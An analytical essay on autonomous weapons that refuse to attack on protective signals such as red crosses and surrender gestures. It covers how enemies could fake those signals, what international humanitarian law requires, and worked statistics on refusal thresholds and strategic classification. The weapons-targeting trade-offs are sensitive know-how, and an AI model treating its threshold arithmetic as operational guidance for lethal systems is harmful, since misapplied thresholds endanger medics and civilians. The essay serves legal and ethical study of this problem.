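*Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (Galliott and Scholz, 2018) presents the most developed design for a weapon that refuses to attack without being easy to exploit. The paper contrasts this design with "maximally-just" AI, which would reason about everything that law and ethics permit or require, including whether an attack is proportionate. Its example of maximally-just AI is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a prototype that checks proposed lethal actions against the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

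Their own MinAI has a much narrower task. Humans select the target and supply the target data. The weapon then checks the target area for protected symbols, protected locations and signs of surrender. If it detects an unexpected one, it does not carry out the order and follows a fail-safe procedure instead. It also keeps a log so that humans can review what happened. If what it detects was expected, the weapon continues, because humans have already accounted for it during targeting.

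Galliott and Scholz limit refusals to the unexpected partly to deal with deception. Suppose an enemy paints a red cross on an ammunition depot after planners have chosen it as a target. The first missile aborts and logs the reason. The army asks the Red Cross whether it knows of a medical site there. If it does not, planners can order a second strike and list the cross as expected, so that the second missile will ignore it.

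In this case the army has lost one missile and some time to the fake. That is a small gain for the owner of a fixed depot, but it may be all the crew of a mobile rocket launcher needs. Galliott and Scholz also see an advantage in the deception, because checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross could reveal anomalies. They suggest that wide-area surveillance might detect later attempts to misuse the emblem because it is so distinctive.

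Their treatment of hostile acts is less convincing. They argue that a target that damages the weapon's sensor in self-defence is not behaving as a humanitarian object would, so the refusal function is not needed. But a gun crew beside a hospital might fire at the missile without the hospital's consent. If the crew blinded the sensor, the patients would lose the refusal function's protection because of the crew's actions.

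Galliott and Scholz accept that fitting MinAI to an existing weapon would require a legal review under Article 36 of AP I. The article covers new weapons and, according to the 1987 commentary, modified ones. By the same reasoning, an army that later made the refusal criteria substantially more sceptical should probably review the weapon again.

### A clinic that planners have judged fake

Suppose planners spend a week watching a building with a red cross on its roof, see armed men going in and out, and conclude that the cross is false. In fact the building is a clinic, and the men were bringing in wounded comrades. The planners order a strike and list the cross as an expected feature of the target. The missile's camera recognises the cross correctly, but the missile continues because the cross is on the list.

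An ordinary missile would also have killed the people inside, but the design gives them no protection against the planners' mistake. The planners correctly expected the camera to see a cross, but they wrongly believed it was fake. Galliott and Scholz's rule treats an expected cross as a fake one. The problem could spread if an army came to expect deception everywhere. Commanders who listed every raised hand as an expected trick would disable the refusals without changing the software.

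How often this would matter depends on why armies hit protected people and places. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* cites an analysis of more than 1,000 incidents of civilian casualties, which found that the vast majority resulted from human error, with decision-makers either missing signs that civilians were present or mistaking civilians for combatants. A minimally-just weapon is well suited to catching the signs that people miss. In Yemen, for example, most attacks on hospitals happened during dynamic targeting, in which forces choose targets at short notice and may not check them properly against no-strike lists. A red cross in the target area would usually be unexpected, so the weapon would abort.

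The weapon would help less when planners had studied the evidence but misread it. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians. The US military had mistaken the water jugs he loaded into his car for explosives. According to Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, the inspector general who investigated the strike cited confirmation bias. Planners already convinced that a building is a command post might take a red cross on its roof as further evidence of deceit.

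Checking with the Red Cross before the strike could save the clinic, but Galliott and Scholz do not require the strike to wait for an answer. The answer might also be wrong, because medical facilities can move into tents or other buildings, and the Red Cross may not know about a clinic that local doctors opened last week. If planners treat a missing record as proof of fraud, the check will make them more confident in their mistake.

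Planners could also let their judgement expire when conditions change. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, from the US research organisation CNA, proposes using AI to compare the images behind an estimate of civilian harm with more recent ones and look for small differences, such as extra vehicles near a building. A weapon linked to this software could still expect the cross but abort if a row of ambulances appeared. This would help if a building had become a clinic since the planners last looked, but not if they had been wrong from the start.

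### Later designs and current practice

Scholz returned to the idea with three new co-authors in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, which calls it "Protective AI". An appendix lists the possible combinations of what the target is and what the operator and the machine each perceive it to be. It makes no exception for symbols that planners expected. If the operator thinks a protected site is unprotected and the machine perceives it as protected, the machine prevents the attack, so the clinic survives.

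The same rule lets a fake stop an attack by deceiving only the machine. The appendix calls this "false protection" and notes that the military objective is not achieved. The later design thus allows some refusals to be exploited, which the word "unexpected" would have prevented, in order to protect people whom planners have misjudged. Scholz and his co-authors suggest that new legal restrictions should deal with deliberate deception. But they also say that human judgement can override AI recommendations, and an override would put the clinic back in danger.

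The proposed technical answer to deception is to use more evidence. If an enemy paints a red cross on a tank, the AI should recognise the tank's outline and detect the conflict with the emblem. Other sources might show that the vehicle has no official ICRC beacon and that military forces are massing nearby. This would expose a crude fake, but the same evidence could count against a real ambulance. Some armies use armoured ambulances that resemble fighting vehicles, some ambulances have no beacon, and those that collect wounded soldiers have to go where the soldiers are.

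Companies already offer software with some of the necessary recognition abilities. The same paper shows Athena AI, a commercial Australian system, identifying a person with a white flag and two people with raised hands standing apart from a rifle. Riotact (2023), a Canberra news site, describes military vision software that detects the red cross and red crescent and can tell whether people are standing, lying down or holding up their hands. In a product sheet, Athena AI (2023) promises a faster path from sensor to weapon and better compliance with the law of armed conflict. Athena AI is a decision-support tool, so a human still decides whether to hold fire.

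According to Just Security's 2026 article, the US Defense Department does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian actors and has no clear standard for measuring whether they do. The article proposes pass/fail tests in which an algorithm must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. It acknowledges that enemies may misuse emblems, but argues that these crimes do not remove the duty to protect civilians. Such tests would detect systems that wrongly reject genuine emblems. But unless the tests also included false emblems, a system that spared every red cross would pass, and the army would not learn how easily an enemy could exploit it.

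The Pentagon's best-known dispute over AI restrictions in 2026 was with a supplier, Anthropic, which had declined to let its products be used for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. The Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) described the rejection as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards on weapons development. However, an enemy could not have triggered these limits by waving a white flag, so the dispute is weak evidence of how the Pentagon would treat refusals that an enemy could trigger.

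## What the law requires when a protective signal may be fake

Designers cannot choose refusal criteria on military grounds alone, because the army that buys the weapon must be able to use it lawfully. International humanitarian law (IHL) does not require an attacker to be certain about a target, but it limits how he may act on a suspicion. The limits differ for a man raising his hands to surrender, a hospital, and a civilian such as a farmer.

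### The presumption in doubt

Two articles of AP I establish the presumption in doubt. Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, that person "shall be considered to be ...". Article 52(3) applies to objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as churches, houses and schools. An attacker who is unsure whether the enemy is using one of them for military action must presume that the enemy is not.

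The law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts argue in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the word "presumption" overstates the first rule. The negotiators of AP I replaced "presumed" with "considered" in the article on persons, partly because several delegations wanted wording that soldiers could follow. Nasu and Watts conclude that a soldier has to act honestly on the information he has, but does not have to start from a legal assumption and then disprove it.

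The rule on objects covers only those normally devoted solely to civilian use, which, according to Nasu and Watts, excludes means of transport. On this reading, the lorries in the false medical convoy would get no benefit of the doubt, although anyone aboard would. A purpose-built civilian ambulance has a stronger claim to the benefit of the doubt, since it is normally used only as an ambulance.

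Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough, and states interpret this differently. The United Kingdom applies the rule only in cases of "substantial doubt". Under Norway's military manual, attackers weigh the degree of doubt against the importance of the attack and the consequences of not carrying it out, which supports setting separate refusal criteria for each kind of mission. Denmark's manual has a section on when the presumption does not apply. Nasu and Watts infer that the presumption applies only when an attacker has mixed indications. There is doubt about a house with washing on the line and a military aerial on the roof, but not about one with a machine gun firing from its window.

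Lawyers have not settled whether the presumption binds states that have not joined AP I. The ICRC's study of customary law does not list it as a rule, though its commentary offers some support for the idea. No treaty extends the presumption to civil wars, where fighters are most likely to look like civilians.

### The US position

The Pentagon's 2015 Law of War Manual rejected any presumption of civilian status, partly because it would demand more certainty than combat allows. Another reason was that fighters who hide among civilians might exploit the presumption, which would put civilians at greater risk and undermine respect for the law. This second reason is close to the compliance paradox.

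In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed its position. Commanders now "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the information available at the time indicates they are military objectives. A new section describes feasible precautions for verifying targets. When the Pentagon announced the change, it added that the law does not stop commanders from acting quickly on good-faith assessments, even in high-intensity wars.

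Nasu and Watts object that the manual's new text goes further than AP I, because the presumption no longer depends on doubt. A commentary in Lawfare, a US website on national security law, argues that attackers need not be free of doubt, but that some doubts are too serious for an attack to count as a good-faith decision. The manual does not specify how strongly the information must point to a military objective before an attacker may act, so two programmers could follow it and choose quite different thresholds. It is authoritative guidance for Pentagon personnel, as the department's general counsel explained in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, but it does not necessarily express the view of the whole US government.

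The 2023 wording appears to be still current, but the policy around it changed in 2025 and 2026. Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration had ended a programme that called for real-time mapping of civilians before an attack. Current and former officials told her that the administration had also broadened its categories of target and lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed senior military lawyers and abolished teams that had helped limit civilian harm. Rose and Allam (2026) found in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that by August the backlash over civilian deaths had made a partial restoration of the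 programme possible.

These changes can weaken the presumption even if its wording stays the same, because a commander without a map of where civilians are will see fewer reasons to doubt that a target is military.

### Verification and what an attacker should recognise

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is neither civilian nor specially protected, as medical units are. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected. A missile that aborts when it detects an unexpected red cross automates the second duty.

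Article 41 protects anyone who is "recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as hors de combat. The word "should" means that an attacker cannot excuse himself just by showing that he believed a surrender was fake. The philosopher Nathan Wood explains in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) that the test depends on the information reasonably available when the attacker decided. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after a German general tried by a US tribunal at Nuremberg. The law requires more of an infantryman clearing a trench, who can hear screams and look at a wounded man before firing, than of a pilot strafing the same trench from a fast jet, who can do neither.

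Suppose a robot's camera shows a man with empty hands raised and no weapon near him, but the robot fires because its designers raised the threshold for accepting a surrender. Under the rule, the army could hardly argue that the information was unavailable, because the robot's software received it and gave it less weight.

A robot without a camera would have had less information, so its owner might seem to owe the man less. That would reward armies for building weapons with poor sensors. Wood partly avoids this by limiting where a commander may send such weapons. He would rule out some missions as too risky, but would allow highly limited systems on missions where failure could lead to a military calamity. An army that regards most of its missions as that critical would therefore face few restrictions.

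### What ends protection

The person surrendering has to make the surrender clear. The ICRC describes surrender as putting up one's hands, throwing away one's weapons, raising a white flag or clearly expressing the intention to stop fighting in some other suitable way. Aircraft can waggle their wings, and ships can lower their flags. Sparrow thinks a robot has to identify the intention behind such signals, partly because their meaning varies between countries and types of unit. Wood replies that AP I requires a clear expression of intent and does not require the attacker to guess at anything more. He adds that the recognised gestures usually leave a soldier without the means to fight, and that a white flag does not protect someone who keeps shooting under it. If Wood is right, a machine can comply without judging whether a surrender is sincere, although soldiers could still resume fighting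 once it had left.

The US manual adds two conditions that give designers more latitude to doubt a surrender signal. The surrender must be genuine, and it must be feasible for the opposing force to accept, meaning that the force can practically and safely take custody of the soldiers. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (2023), from DCAF, a Geneva centre on security governance, divides surrender into an attempt, a period of processing and completion. An autonomous weapon that cannot take prisoners can respond only to the attempt, so a strict reading of the US feasibility condition could rule out surrender to it unless troops are near.

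AP I contains no feasibility condition of this kind. Under Article 41, captors who cannot evacuate prisoners because of unusual combat conditions must release them and take feasible precautions for their safety. This rule shows that the negotiators did not regard an inability to hold prisoners as permission to kill them, but it covers only people already in the enemy's power, so it does not settle the case of men waving at a drone. An army that routinely relies on the feasibility condition could also breach AP I's ban on conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors.

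Medical units keep their protection longer when they come under suspicion. They lose it only if someone uses them, outside their humanitarian function, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. Even then, protection normally ends only after the attacker has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the unit has ignored it. Under AP I, it is not a harmful act for medical staff to carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, for sentries to guard the unit, or for wounded fighters to be inside, along with rifles that the staff have taken from them. The armed men whom planners saw entering the clinic in the earlier example would therefore not have ended its protection.

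These rules apply to real medical units. A rocket launcher marked with a red cross was never protected, so the law does not entitle its crew to a warning. But an attacker watching from a distance often cannot tell a fake ambulance from a real one that is being misused, or from a real one with an armed guard. If he skips the warning because he is convinced that the cross is fake, he loses a chance to discover that he is wrong.

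Civilians lose protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. Wood notes that this can include acting as a lookout, directing mortar fire by mobile phone or carrying supplies to fighting units, none of which a camera can easily identify. He argues that in a civil war, attackers often have to hold fire on people without uniforms until their actions amount to participation. Carrying a rifle may not be enough, because civilians in a failed state may need one to protect themselves.

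Hardening must therefore differ for each signal. For surrender, the system needs to assess how clear the gesture is and whether any hostile act contradicts it. For a hospital, it needs evidence of harmful conduct, and for a man in ordinary clothes, evidence of what he is doing now. Giving all three signals less weight does not satisfy any of these rules.

### Suspecting a whole class of signals

Suppose an enemy has used three fake ambulances in a month. Additional Protocol I does not expressly address whether the other side's software may then treat looking like an ambulance as weaker evidence that a vehicle is protected.

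AP I's wording suggests that suspicion must concern the particular person or object. Article 50(1) refers to "a person", medical units lose protection through acts committed with that unit, and civilians lose it through their own participation in hostilities. If somebody paints a red cross on a lorry, the driver of a real ambulance has done nothing to lose protection. Article 51(8) adds that one side's violations do not release the other from its obligations towards civilians. AP I also bans reprisals against civilians and medical units, so an army may not stop respecting the red cross to punish an enemy for misusing it. Even the 2015 US manual, which rejected the presumption of civilian status, forbade attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations".

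However, IHL judges attackers by the information available to them, including what they know of the enemy's habits. If gunmen have twice come through a checkpoint in ambulances, its commander would be foolish to ignore this when the next ambulance arrives. Some legal experts count an enemy's history of perfidy among the facts that bear on whether an offer of surrender is genuine. Sparrow accepts that troops may attack people who show the usual signs of surrender if the troops can reasonably conclude that they are feigning.

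The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because AP I requires an attacker to hold fire when there is doubt about whether a person or object is civilian. Three false ambulances may create such doubt about a fourth that had looked clearly protected. The earlier cases can justify stopping the fourth ambulance or sending a drone to look at it, but attacking it requires evidence about that vehicle itself. Article 57 probably requires the army to make such checks where feasible, since it now knows that a red cross alone proves little.

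AP I has no rule that a doubtful surrender must be presumed genuine, so attackers have more room to suspect one because of what others have done. The test is whether the attacker should have recognised the surrender in the circumstances. If soldiers from one battalion have repeatedly feigned surrender, that is arguably part of the circumstances when others from the battalion raise their hands. It is a much weaker reason to distrust soldiers from a distant battalion with no history of feigning surrender.

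A fleet-wide software update doesn't account for this difference, so it is hard to defend even if we accept that an attacker may use everything he knows. An army with good evidence of local deception could limit the change to one sector and let it expire after a few days unless new evidence appeared.

Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, examines who is responsible for the harm when an enemy tricks an AI system. He writes that most countermeasures against AI are lawful ruses and do not reduce the attacking side's duties to distinguish between targets and take precautions. Those duties continue even if the enemy breaks the law. He compares this to the use of human shields, where an attacker may not carry out a disproportionate strike and blame the excess deaths on the side that used the shields.

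Kwik argues that an attacker's duties include preparing for foreseeable tricks. The attacker must keep its systems reliable, monitor them, and intervene if enemy interference creates unexpected dangers for civilians. Commanders may rely on their own military's legal review of a weapon, but they must stay alert to signs in the field that the enemy has compromised it. The law therefore encourages developers to harden systems against fakes, provided that the hardening does not make the systems worse at recognising civilians.

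Responsibility can sometimes move to the enemy. Under the Oslo Manual, a 2020 expert restatement of the law that Kwik discusses, it passes to a hacker who takes control of a weapon, or who interferes with it to make it fire at civilians or at targets he chooses. If the hacker merely foresees that his interference will make the weapon indiscriminate, the attacker's duties seem to stay with the weapon's owner. An enemy who sends out false ambulances so that an army will start shooting at real ones may have an equally bad intention, but he has not touched the weapon. The army almost certainly keeps the attacker's duties, because it raised the threshold for accepting a protective signal itself.

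### How reliable a system has to be

No system will classify every signal correctly, so someone has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable. Sparrow's three possible standards for recognising surrender rest on different moral views. People who justify the laws of war by their results should accept a robot that performs as well as soldiers actually do, because replacing soldiers with it would not increase the number of surrendering people killed. But people who think surrendering gives someone a right not to be attacked should require the robot to perform at least as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort.

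The argument for near-perfection is that soldiers have a duty never to attack someone who has surrendered, even though people may excuse an honest mistake. Human senses and attention limit what anyone can ask of a soldier, but there is no obvious limit to how well a machine could perform. Sparrow considers this standard arguable but more contentious than the other two.

Widespread deception makes the first standard less attractive. If soldiers who have met many fakes become quicker to shoot, a robot can match their actual performance while killing more people who are surrendering. The enemy's perfidy would then lower the standard for machines as well. The second standard would change less because it is based on what a conscientious soldier would do with the same information, though he too may reasonably become more careful.

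In a December 2025 article, Wood replies to critics, including Sparrow, who he thinks expect more of autonomous weapons than IHL does. He argues that the duty to distinguish binds the people who launch attacks, and that rifles and bombs don't distinguish anything. A commander should therefore ask whether he may use a particular weapon on a particular mission, given its known faults. Wood also thinks that machines can reliably recognise gestures such as laying down arms and raising hands, and reports that some existing platforms do.

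Wood illustrates the argument with an enemy headquarters where five to ten civilians work. A bomb would kill everyone inside. An armed drone would kill the soldiers and an expected three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood stipulates that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate to the military gain, so the bomb would pass the proportionality test. He concludes that the commander must still use the drone, because the law requires commanders to choose the less harmful means.

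The argument is persuasive largely because it compares the drone with a bomb. If the alternative were an unhardened version of the same drone, and that version spared more civilians without any military disadvantage, the duty to choose the less harmful means would count against the hardened one. The example is also of little use for judging attacks on people who are surrendering. AP I's proportionality rule counts harm to civilians, so shooting uniformed clerks with their hands up would not make a drone look worse in Wood's calculation, even though Article 41 protects them.

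Wood's approach still demands a lot of commanders. They must know what a system does poorly, and whether and in which situations it is likely to hit protected people. For a hardened system, this includes the share of genuine signals it rejects. Without that figure, a commander does not know enough to decide whether sending the system into a town is lawful.

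## The arithmetic of doubt

The share of genuine signals that a system rejects depends on how much proof its designers demand and how good its evidence is. Whether that share is tolerable depends on how many fakes there are, how much harm each kind of error does, and how the enemy responds. An invented example can show how these factors interact.

### A thousand ambulances and ten fakes

Suppose that over several months, 1,000 genuine medical vehicles and 10 fakes come within range of an army's weapons. Software combines each vehicle's markings, transponder code and movements into an authenticity score. Genuine vehicles score 2 on average and fakes score 0. Scores in each group follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds fall within one point of the group's average. The system protects every vehicle that reaches a threshold score, and the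 army attacks the rest. These numbers are made up, and real recognition models do not produce scores this tidy.

With the threshold at 0, half the fakes pass, so the army makes 5 exploited refusals. It also makes 23 wrongful rejections, because about 2.3 per cent of genuine vehicles score more than two points below their average. When the designers harden the system by raising the threshold to 1, only 1.6 fakes pass on average, but wrongful rejections rise to 159. The army stops 3.4 more fakes and attacks 136 more genuine vehicles, or about 40 for each extra fake stopped. Its supplier could truthfully advertise a two-thirds cut in successful fakes without mentioning the additional attacks on genuine vehicles.

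Suppose the designers improve the evidence instead, so that genuine vehicles score 4 on average while fakes still score 0. With a threshold of 2, the system rejects 23 genuine vehicles and accepts 0.2 fakes. Medics are as safe as they were under the original system, and fewer fakes pass than under the hardened one. This is possible because the gap between the two averages has grown from two standard deviations to four. Raising the threshold leaves that gap unchanged and protects the army's soldiers by putting the people in ambulances at greater risk.

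Hardening does so much damage here because genuine vehicles outnumber fakes by 100 to 1. Statisticians call a group's share of the population its base rate, and people easily forget it when they judge a single case. A vehicle that scores 0 looks like an average fake. Only a small share of genuine vehicles score that low, but genuine vehicles are so common that they still make up 93 per cent of those scoring 0.

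| Score | Chance of being genuine if real and fake vehicles are equally common | Chance of being genuine with 1,000 real and 10 fake |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 99% |
| 0 | 12% | 93% |
| −1 | 2% | 65% |
| −2 | 0.2% | 20% |

A careless developer could report the middle column by mistake. Fakes are rare, so he might duplicate the few fake examples he has, or discard most of the genuine ones, until the software trains on equal numbers of each. The software would then give a vehicle scoring 0 a 12 per cent chance of being genuine, and an officer who trusted that figure would conclude that the vehicle was probably a fake. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a formula for converting probabilities from one base rate to another. The formula assumes that only the proportions of real and fake vehicles have changed since training, which is no longer true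 if the enemy keeps improving his fakes.

### When firing has the lower expected cost

The example counts errors without weighing them. To weigh them, let p be the probability that a vehicle is genuine, C the cost of killing a genuine bearer of protection, and M the cost of sparing a fake. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the army fires, its expected cost is p × C. If it holds fire, its expected cost is (1 − p) × M. Firing therefore has the lower expected cost only if

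p × C < (1 − p) × M, which is the same as p < M / (C + M).

This applies a general rule that Elkan sets out, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected harm when some mistakes do more harm than others.

Suppose that killing the people in a genuine ambulance is 20 times as bad as sparing a fake. Firing then minimises expected harm only if p, the probability that the vehicle is genuine, is below 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. If the red cross is the only evidence, p is the genuine share of all the vehicles that display it. With 1,000 genuine vehicles on the roads, ten fakes would lower p only to 99 per cent, and the enemy would need more than 20,000 to bring it below 4.8 per cent. Painting 20,000 lorries would be very difficult, but broadcasting 20,000 false transponder codes might not be, so fakes are more likely to reach that number with electronic signals than with painted crosses.

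The authenticity scores add evidence about each vehicle, but the weaker evidence hardly changes the conclusion. With ten fakes and C = 20M, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is about −2.8, at which the system accepts practically every vehicle, real or fake. The hardened threshold of 1 would be best only if there were 20,000 fakes, and the original threshold of 0 only if there were about 2,700. With the better evidence, it becomes reasonable for the army to act on suspicions it would otherwise have to ignore. The best threshold is then about 0.1, at which the system stops more than half the fakes and wrongly rejects about one genuine vehicle in 20,000.

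Local knowledge has a similar effect. Suppose all ten fakes operate on one road that only 20 genuine ambulances use. The best threshold for that road, even with the weaker evidence, is about −0.8. It stops two of the ten fakes and has about a 5 per cent chance of rejecting any of the 20 ambulances. Applying the same threshold to all 1,000 genuine vehicles would reject two or three of them, nearly all on roads where nobody has faked anything.

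Sparing a fake can also be the worse error. If a false medical aircraft could bomb a city, sparing it might be 20 times as bad as shooting down a real one. The rule would then permit firing at an aircraft with a 90 per cent chance of being genuine, since the limit would be 20/21, or 95 per cent. Elkan accepts this kind of result in banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Yet even with this ratio, the best threshold is only about 0.2 if fakes are as rare and the evidence as weak as in the example. An army that chose a threshold of 1 would be acting as though sparing a fake were 100 times as bad as killing a genuine crew.

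Costs are also easy to count twice. Elkan found inconsistent costs in a published dataset of loan applicants. They charged the bank for refusing a good customer but not for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same after either refusal. An army would make a similar mistake if it counted the soldiers killed by a spared fake as a cost of sparing it, and also counted saving those same soldiers as a benefit of destroying it. M would then be twice its true size, and the system would fire too readily.

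### Objections to pricing lives

Many people would refuse to put numbers on C and M. Under the rule with C = 20M, an army may fire at vehicles with a 4 per cent chance of being genuine. If it does this often enough, one in every 25 vehicles it destroys will be a real ambulance. Anyone who believes that medics and patients have a right not to be attacked will deny that 24 military successes can justify their deaths, especially since the army gets the benefit while other people bear the risk.

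The army also chooses the ratio, and it has every reason to think that M is large, because M includes its own dead.

The rule also relies on base rates, so if enough other people fake the red cross, it eventually permits firing at a real ambulance whose crew has done nothing unusual. Under AP I, a medical unit does not lose its protection because others fake the emblem, so the base rate is better used to decide how carefully to check an ambulance.

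Defenders of the rule can reply that any threshold implies a judgment about the value of lives, even if nobody states it. Designers have to set the threshold somewhere, and each setting saves some people and exposes others. The designers who chose 1 may never have discussed what a medic's life is worth, but their choice makes sense only if it is worth far less than the lives weighed against it. Defenders can add that the legal test of proportionality already weighs civilian deaths against military advantage.

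That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because proportionality governs harm to civilians near a military target and does not permit aiming at them. Its strength depends largely on whether a mistaken strike on an ambulance is more like incidental harm, because the army was trying to hit a fake, or a direct attack, because it aimed at the ambulance. People who take the second view can still use the arithmetic. They could first limit wrongful rejections to the level a conscientious soldier would achieve, then look for the system that stops the most fakes within that limit. They can also use the formula in reverse to work out what trade-off a proposed threshold implies, and ask whether anyone would defend it in public.

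### The enemy's choice

The example so far assumes that the enemy sends ten fakes whatever the army does. In reality, an army that honours nearly every red cross encourages the enemy to fake more of them. This is the compliance paradox in numerical form, and it is the best argument for a higher threshold than the cost rule gives.

An enemy who weighs gains against costs will keep faking as long as

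probability of acceptance × gain from a successful fake > cost of an attempt.

If the gain from a successful fake is ten times the loss from attempting one, the army has to reduce the probability of accepting a fake below 10 per cent to make faking not worthwhile. In the worked example, that requires a threshold of about 1.28. At that threshold, the system would reject about 236 of the 1,000 genuine vehicles with the weaker evidence and about 3 with the better evidence.

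| Gain divided by cost | Acceptance must fall below | Genuine vehicles rejected, weaker evidence | Genuine vehicles rejected, better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 23 | fewer than 1 |
| 5 | 20% | 123 | about 1 |
| 10 | 10% | 236 | 3 |
| 50 | 2% | 521 | 26 |
| 100 | 1% | 628 | 47 |

Fakes that take few resources are therefore the hardest to deter. A false transponder code takes almost none to send, so it may be worth sending even if it works once in a hundred attempts. An army relying on the weaker evidence would have to reject most genuine vehicles to remove the incentive to send false codes.

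Deterrence can still be justified if there would otherwise be very many fakes. With C = 20M, rejecting 236 genuine vehicles is as bad as sparing about 4,700 fakes. An army with the weaker evidence would therefore do better to honour every emblem unless it expected more than about 4,700 fakes for every 1,000 genuine vehicles. With the better evidence, the break-even point falls to about 66. Sceptical refusal criteria could thus be justified with the better evidence even where they are not with the weaker evidence.

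The calculation assumes that the enemy's fakes stay as crude as before. If he improves them until they average 1 instead of 0, the army has to raise its threshold to 2.28 to keep acceptance of fakes under 10 per cent. It would then reject 611 genuine vehicles with the weaker evidence and 43 with the better. But better fakes cost more, so the enemy gains less for what he spends, and the army may not have to raise the threshold that far. The calculation also assumes that the enemy knows roughly how often his fakes succeed. An enemy who overestimates his chances will keep faking after it has stopped benefiting him, while genuine medics suffer the full harm of the higher threshold.

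### Strategic classification and social burden

Computer scientists have studied this problem in civilian life, where people alter what a decision-maker sees to get a loan or a university place. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the field its name. It gives the example of a school that notices pupils from homes with many books do well, and starts to favour them. Parents respond by filling the attic with books that nobody reads. In the model, a "Jury" publishes a rule, and a "Contestant" then changes his features only if he gains more from acceptance than he loses by making the change.

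Most early work in the field was about how the Jury could stay accurate. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) asked how keeping the Jury accurate affects honest applicants, and proved a theorem that seems to describe the medics' predicament. The theorem relies on a few definitions.

- Each person has features x, such as a credit history, and is either genuine (y = 1) or not (y = 0). The likelihood ℓ(x) is the probability that someone with features x is genuine.
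- The institution's rule f accepts some features and rejects others. A person may change x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′).
- Institutional utility is the share of people whom the rule classifies correctly after they have made their changes.
- A person's burden is the lowest cost at which he could get accepted. Social burden is the average burden of the people who are genuine.

The theorem also assumes that changing one's features to look more genuine, which means moving to a higher likelihood, always has a cost. That cost grows with the size of the increase, while moving to a lower likelihood is free.

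The proof begins by reducing every rule to a threshold. A person whom the institution would otherwise reject looks for the accepted features that are easiest to acquire. Given the assumption about costs, these are always the accepted features with the lowest likelihood. Nothing else about the rule affects who gets in or how hard it is for them, so the institution loses nothing by accepting everyone whose likelihood is above a single threshold.

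If nobody altered their features, the most accurate threshold would be 0.5, because accepting a person who is more likely fake than genuine adds more errors than it removes. Once people can alter their features, some who started below 0.5 pass that threshold. The institution can improve accuracy by raising the threshold until only people who started at 0.5 or higher can reach it. Raising it further reduces accuracy.

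Raising the threshold to keep out fakes never makes it easier to reach. If the rise changes the institution's accuracy, it must have shut out people who could previously qualify. The model gives everyone some chance of being genuine, so some of those people are genuine, and they now need more effort to qualify. Any threshold with a higher institutional utility than a threshold of 0.5 therefore also places a higher social burden on genuine people.

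### How much of the theorem survives in war

In the model, honest people who started at 0.5 or higher still get in at the institution's best threshold, but they have to spend time or money on looking better. An ambulance crew can sometimes do this too, by repairing a transponder or waiting for an approved route. A crew under shellfire often can't, and it is attacked if its score falls short. The worked example assumes that no genuine vehicle can improve its score. Real crews fall somewhere between these two extremes, so social burden probably understates the harm hardening would do to them.

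The theorem also weighs both errors equally, since accuracy counts a wrongly rejected medic and a wrongly accepted fake as one mistake each. If killing a genuine crew is 20 times as bad as sparing a fake, the cost rule replaces 0.5 with 1/21, and each step of the proof still works. The conflict between the army and the medics remains, but it starts from a system that accepts claims on much weaker evidence, and it ends at the army's best threshold. An army whose threshold is already higher than that can lower it and help both its own cause and the medics. The hardened army in the worked example is in this position when C = 20M and there are only ten fakes.

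Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, allow any weights for the two errors and add a second group, whose members find it harder to change their features. The institution cannot apply different rules to the two groups. Whatever the weights, its best threshold wrongly admits people from the group that can fake more easily and wrongly excludes genuine members of the other. In a war, a well-supplied force can fit a weapons carrier with fresh markings and a working transponder, while volunteers who collect the wounded in a borrowed van may have neither. A threshold chosen with both in mind would tend to let the carrier through and reject the van.

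Helping the poorer group does not always solve this. Hu and colleagues found cases in which subsidising that group's costs benefited the institution but left both groups worse off, because the subsidy changed which rule was best for the institution. Similarly, an army might give transponders to volunteers and then treat any vehicle without one as suspect. Credit records suggest that such inequalities are real: in a sample of about 300,000 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. In their simulation, each rise in the lender's threshold widened the gap between the two groups' burdens.

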